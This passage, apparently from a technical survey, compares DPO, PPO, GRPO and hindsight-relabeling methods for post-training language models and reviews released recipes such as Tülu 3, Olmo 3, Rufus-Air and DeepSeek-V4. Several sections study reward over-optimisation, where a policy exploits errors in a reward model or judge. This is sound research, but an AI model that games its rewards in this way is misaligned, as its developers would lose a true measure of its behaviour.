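These experiments compare only versions of DPO, so they don't show whether wrong labels would have harmed PPO less. Reward models also need protection from wrong labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) proposes training two reward models together for this purpose.

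Some evidence favours PPO on poor data, although the problem in that data was not randomly flipped labels. Training on Chatbot Arena preferences lowered the safety score of Ivison and colleagues' model from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. Training on Nectar data lowered its coding score from 45.1 to 39.0 with DPO, while with PPO the score was 45.6.

Xu and colleagues found a larger difference on SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for safety and helpfulness. When both methods started from the same model, 99.5 per cent of the PPO model's answers were safe, compared with 55.4 per cent of the DPO model's. The DPO figure rose to 71.8 per cent after extra SFT on safe answers, and to 80.8 per cent when they also removed pairs with two unsafe answers. Removing pairs with two safe answers as well raised it to 95.8 per cent but made the model less helpful, because it could no longer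 learn from those pairs which safe answer was more useful.

Reinforcement learning may therefore cope better with unsuitable or ambiguous pairs. The claim about wrong labels is still largely untested, and none of these results covers hindsight relabeling.

### Prompts without labels

A reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator has seen. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) tests what this adds by comparing DPO with two methods that use a reward model. One trained the policy on its own answers to the labelled prompts, and the other added new prompts without labels. Wenhao Liu's team cites the paper as evidence that reward-free methods are vulnerable to noise, but it is mainly about additional data.

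In experiments, DPO performed poorly and the method that used new prompts did best. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* attributes this to the reward model generalising beyond the labelled examples, which policy training could exploit only if it included further prompts and answers. The experiments used synthetic contextual bandits, which are simple problems where an agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. The results show that an advantage is possible, but not how large it is for language models.

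In language models, Ivison and colleagues found that extra prompts helped when they resembled the test, as with mathematics, but had little or no effect on overall performance. Better reward models also helped less than one might expect. The team trained four, in two sizes and on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of datasets. RewardBench measures how well a reward model ranks answers, and the last two columns show the policy's results after PPO:

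| Reward model | RewardBench | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Average, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The larger UltraFeedback model improved arithmetic by 5 points but raised the overall average by only 0.6.

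There is better evidence that explicit reward models judge unfamiliar answers more accurately. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, separate preference models ranked the online policies' new answers more accurately than the policies did, although the preference models became less accurate as the policies moved away from the original data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) is also about DPO's weakness in judging unfamiliar answers. Razin's team later found this weakness with new wordings but not with new subjects.

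Judging new answers better doesn't guarantee a better policy on new prompts, as shown when DPO outperformed PPO on news articles. Contrastive methods with a ranking model can also use unlabelled prompts. The question Wenhao Liu's team left open is still unanswered for hindsight relabeling.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in a reward model. Leo Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation in 2022, using a gold-standard reward model in place of human judges. As they trained policies against a smaller learned reward model, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the gold-standard model's scores eventually fell. One might expect methods without a reward model to avoid this problem.

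Tang and colleagues adapted this set-up and found the same pattern in both online and offline training. On all four datasets, performance improved and then declined as the policy moved away from the SFT model. The falling accuracy of the preference model partly explains the decline for the online policies. The offline policies were not trained against a separate preference model, but they over-optimised the fixed set of pairs instead. Their best results were also lower, so avoiding a separate model did not give them a safer trade-off. In 2024, Rafailov and others reported a similar decline for DPO, IPO and SLiC, often before the end of the first pass through the data.

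In theory, DPO may even have more ways to go wrong than PPO. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by perfectly optimising a reward model that best fits the preference data also minimises the DPO loss. If that policy exploits an error in the reward model, DPO can therefore find it too. But some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO in this way, because the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the preference pairs.

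Their counterexample has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which the first answer beats the second. The reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the policy gives the first only 0.1 and the third 0.9. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out. The example is extreme, since real language models give every answer some probability, but the team found a milder version in a small trained network. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers unlikely.

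If β is large enough, an explicit KL penalty computed on answers newly sampled from the policy can keep it close to the reference model in cases where DPO's loss on fixed pairs cannot.

No one has run a comparable test of hindsight relabeling with a golden model. The nearest example is Luo's online training, in which answers steadily became shorter.

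## How released models combine the families

Developers who release language models rarely use only one family. After a model's initial training on text, they train it in several more stages, together called post-training, and each stage can use a different method. The best-documented recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then use DPO or a reward model for preferences, and reinforcement learning mainly for tasks where a program can check the answer.

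### DPO for preferences, reinforcement learning for correct answers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes its models' training data, code and intermediate versions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages:

1. SFT on about 940,000 prompts with example answers.
2. DPO, with log-ratios divided by answer length, on 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one.
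3. Reinforcement learning with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half are mathematics questions, and half are instructions with constraints such as a required number of paragraphs. An answer earns 10 points if a program finds it correct and none otherwise.

GPT-4o provides most of the preferences in the second stage. Several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer becomes the dispreferred one. Including answers from the SFT model in some pairs improved the results. Training on labels from five different judge models gave similar average scores, between 56.6 and 57.3.

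These are the scores after each stage:

| | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B: school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B: competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B: following constraints (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B: safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 8B: average of all benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
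| 70B: average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B: average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement over SFT. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about two fifths of the rise in the 8B model's average and more than half of the rise in the 70B model's. Reinforcement learning added little to the averages, but it targeted only GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. It used questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and constraints from IFEval's own list, so the gains may not carry over to less similar tasks. Its effect was clearest in the largest model, whose MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO and then rose to 67.3 after reinforcement learning.

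Lambert and colleagues also tried skipping DPO. On school arithmetic, reinforcement learning earned as much reward on the training questions when it started from an SFT model as when it started from a DPO model. However, the policy trained from the SFT model moved further from its starting point, and starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better test results.

Ai2 kept the same order for its next two generations of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopts the Tülu 3 recipe and extends the final reinforcement-learning stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for both Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

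DPO served different purposes in the two models. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs to extend the model's reasoning beyond what SFT had taught it and to prepare it for reinforcement learning. They report gains at every stage. For Instruct, they added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage brevity. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's core skills while keeping its answers short. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning is also broader than Tülu 3's. It covers code and general chat, and some of the prompts have no answer that a program can verify.

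### Starting from checkable rewards

Some developers go straight to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its V3 base model, with no SFT and no preference data. It used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that the policy might exploit its errors in large-scale training.

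Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage that used GRPO on only 3,995 questions, each paired with a way to check the answer. The questions had to be as hard as possible but still learnable for the model. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Tülu 3's smallest model was trained on about 70 times as many preference pairs as Qwen3 used questions in this stage. The comparison is loose, but it illustrates an advantage of answer checkers, which can score any number of new answers to the same question.

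Ai2 also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which skip both SFT and DPO, to let researchers study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such effects are hard to measure in models with undisclosed training data. If that data includes the test questions, even a meaningless reward can raise the score as much as a real one. To avoid this, they removed prompts that overlapped with Olmo 3's earlier training data.

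Starting from a base model works only if some of its attempts succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a model that had to search for information but wrote malformed queries. Every attempt failed the format check, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. After SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts succeeded and the same reward began to work. The guide adds that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent tasks with checkable rewards. However, they usually start from an instruction-tuned model, which may already have had preference training.

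### Where the preference stage goes

Other developers train for preferences after training for correctness. The open model Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, explain why they chose a similar order at Amazon. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it with SFT followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning:

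| Stage | Source of the reward | Largest gain on a target benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Automatic check | 5.3 (GPQA, science questions) |
| Coding | Automatic check | 7.3 (LiveCodeBench) |
| Following instructions | Language model with a rubric | 24.7 (Multi-challenge) |
| General agent tasks | Rules | 9.8 (Tau2-Retail, customer service) |
| Coding agent tasks | Software tests | 2.2 (SWE-bench Verified) |
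| Search agent tasks | Language model | 5.4 (Seal-0) |
| Preferences | Reward model | 14.4 (Arena-Hard v2, creative writing) |

The order of the stages roughly follows how easily the policy could exploit each reward. A preference reward model is the easiest to exploit, so Chang and colleagues used it last and as briefly as possible. The instruction-following stage came early despite using a rubric, because the model could already do much of what the stage required and had little to gain from exploiting the judge.

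The table doesn't show which stage mattered most, because each gain is on a different benchmark. Earlier experiments and the computing budget influenced the order of the stages, which Chang and colleagues say worked but don't claim is the best. They report that instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the model already trained on reasoning than from the SFT model. After SFT alone, the model already beat the official GLM-4.5-Air on four of the five benchmarks they compared, although the official version had been through reinforcement learning. SFT was also the largest training expense they could account for.

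The preference stage was meant to make answers more concise, helpful and harmless. The policy answered about 76,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public reward model scored the answers, and GRPO updated the policy. A penalty discouraged long answers. This training did not use the human labels in HH-RLHF directly. The win rate on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges the answers, rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The benchmarks include no safety test, so the results don't show whether the model became less harmful.

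Choosing prompts for this stage was difficult. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following. The more varied prompts in HelpSteer3 were too hard for the reward model to score reliably, and scientific reasoning declined. Prompts with complex constraints or agent tasks were also unsuitable because they were too hard to score. The reward model was useful only on a fairly narrow set of prompts, although in principle it can score answers to any prompt.

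DeepSeek has since replaced this kind of reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company writes rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer, and the policy itself judges answers against them. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek claims that this gives robust scores with few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with an ordinary reward model.

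DeepSeek-V4 also ends with a different kind of training. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. A single student model then learned from all of them by minimising

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This stage, on-policy distillation, replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2. It uses no reward, preference pair or feedback label, so it belongs to none of the three families. It is mathematically close to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also minimises a divergence from a target policy, as the derivation of DPO showed. In distillation, the target is a model that already exists, so the student can compare its probabilities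 with the target's directly.

### Hindsight labels in released models

NVIDIA's SteerLM models from 2023 and 2024, which put the desired scores in the prompt, are the best-known released models trained in the hindsight style. The training stages listed for Tülu 3, Olmo 3, Rufus-Air and DeepSeek-V4 include nothing similar. Other developers may still use such labels, since these are only four recipes and closed developers disclose too little to tell. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had published its post-training data.

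Some recent models learn to respond to labels that work like control tokens but are unrelated to quality. Qwen3's SFT examples include a flag for whether the model should reason before answering, and DeepSeek-V4 has a special instruction for its highest level of effort.

Tülu 3 also uses an idea from hindsight relabeling to make preference pairs. GPT-4o relaxes one constraint in an instruction and answers the easier version. That answer breaks the original constraint, so it becomes the dispreferred answer to the original instruction. Hindsight instruction replay instead starts with a failed answer and moves to an easier instruction. In Tülu 3, these pairs substantially improved IFEval scores with little effect on the average score.

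### Correctness and preference are different tests

A checkable reward depends on whether an answer is right, while a preference reward predicts which answer someone would choose. Much of reinforcement learning's recent prominence comes from checkable rewards, which remove several of its usual drawbacks. A checker uses little memory, labels new answers with little effort and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. These advantages don't apply when a user asks for advice or a poem, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about which family handles human preferences best.

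Combining the two kinds of reward can make a model worse. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the checkable reward for school arithmetic, the policy did worse on arithmetic and its average scores became noisier. A reward model was still useful as a starting point for the value network, since PPO worked best when that network began as a copy of a general reward model.

Less reliable rewards may also call for a different algorithm. In Rufus-Air's search stage, where a language model scored the answers, Chang and colleagues dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it magnified small, noisy differences. In a test that changed only this setting, the version without the division solved 55.8 to 64.8 per cent of held-out problems during training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 per cent for the version with it.

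For preference training, Ai2 and Amazon chose different families. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers, but they don't report a comparison of the two. Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO. PPO scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They chose DPO largely because it needed less compute. They hadn't tuned the reward model and thought PPO might do better with more work.
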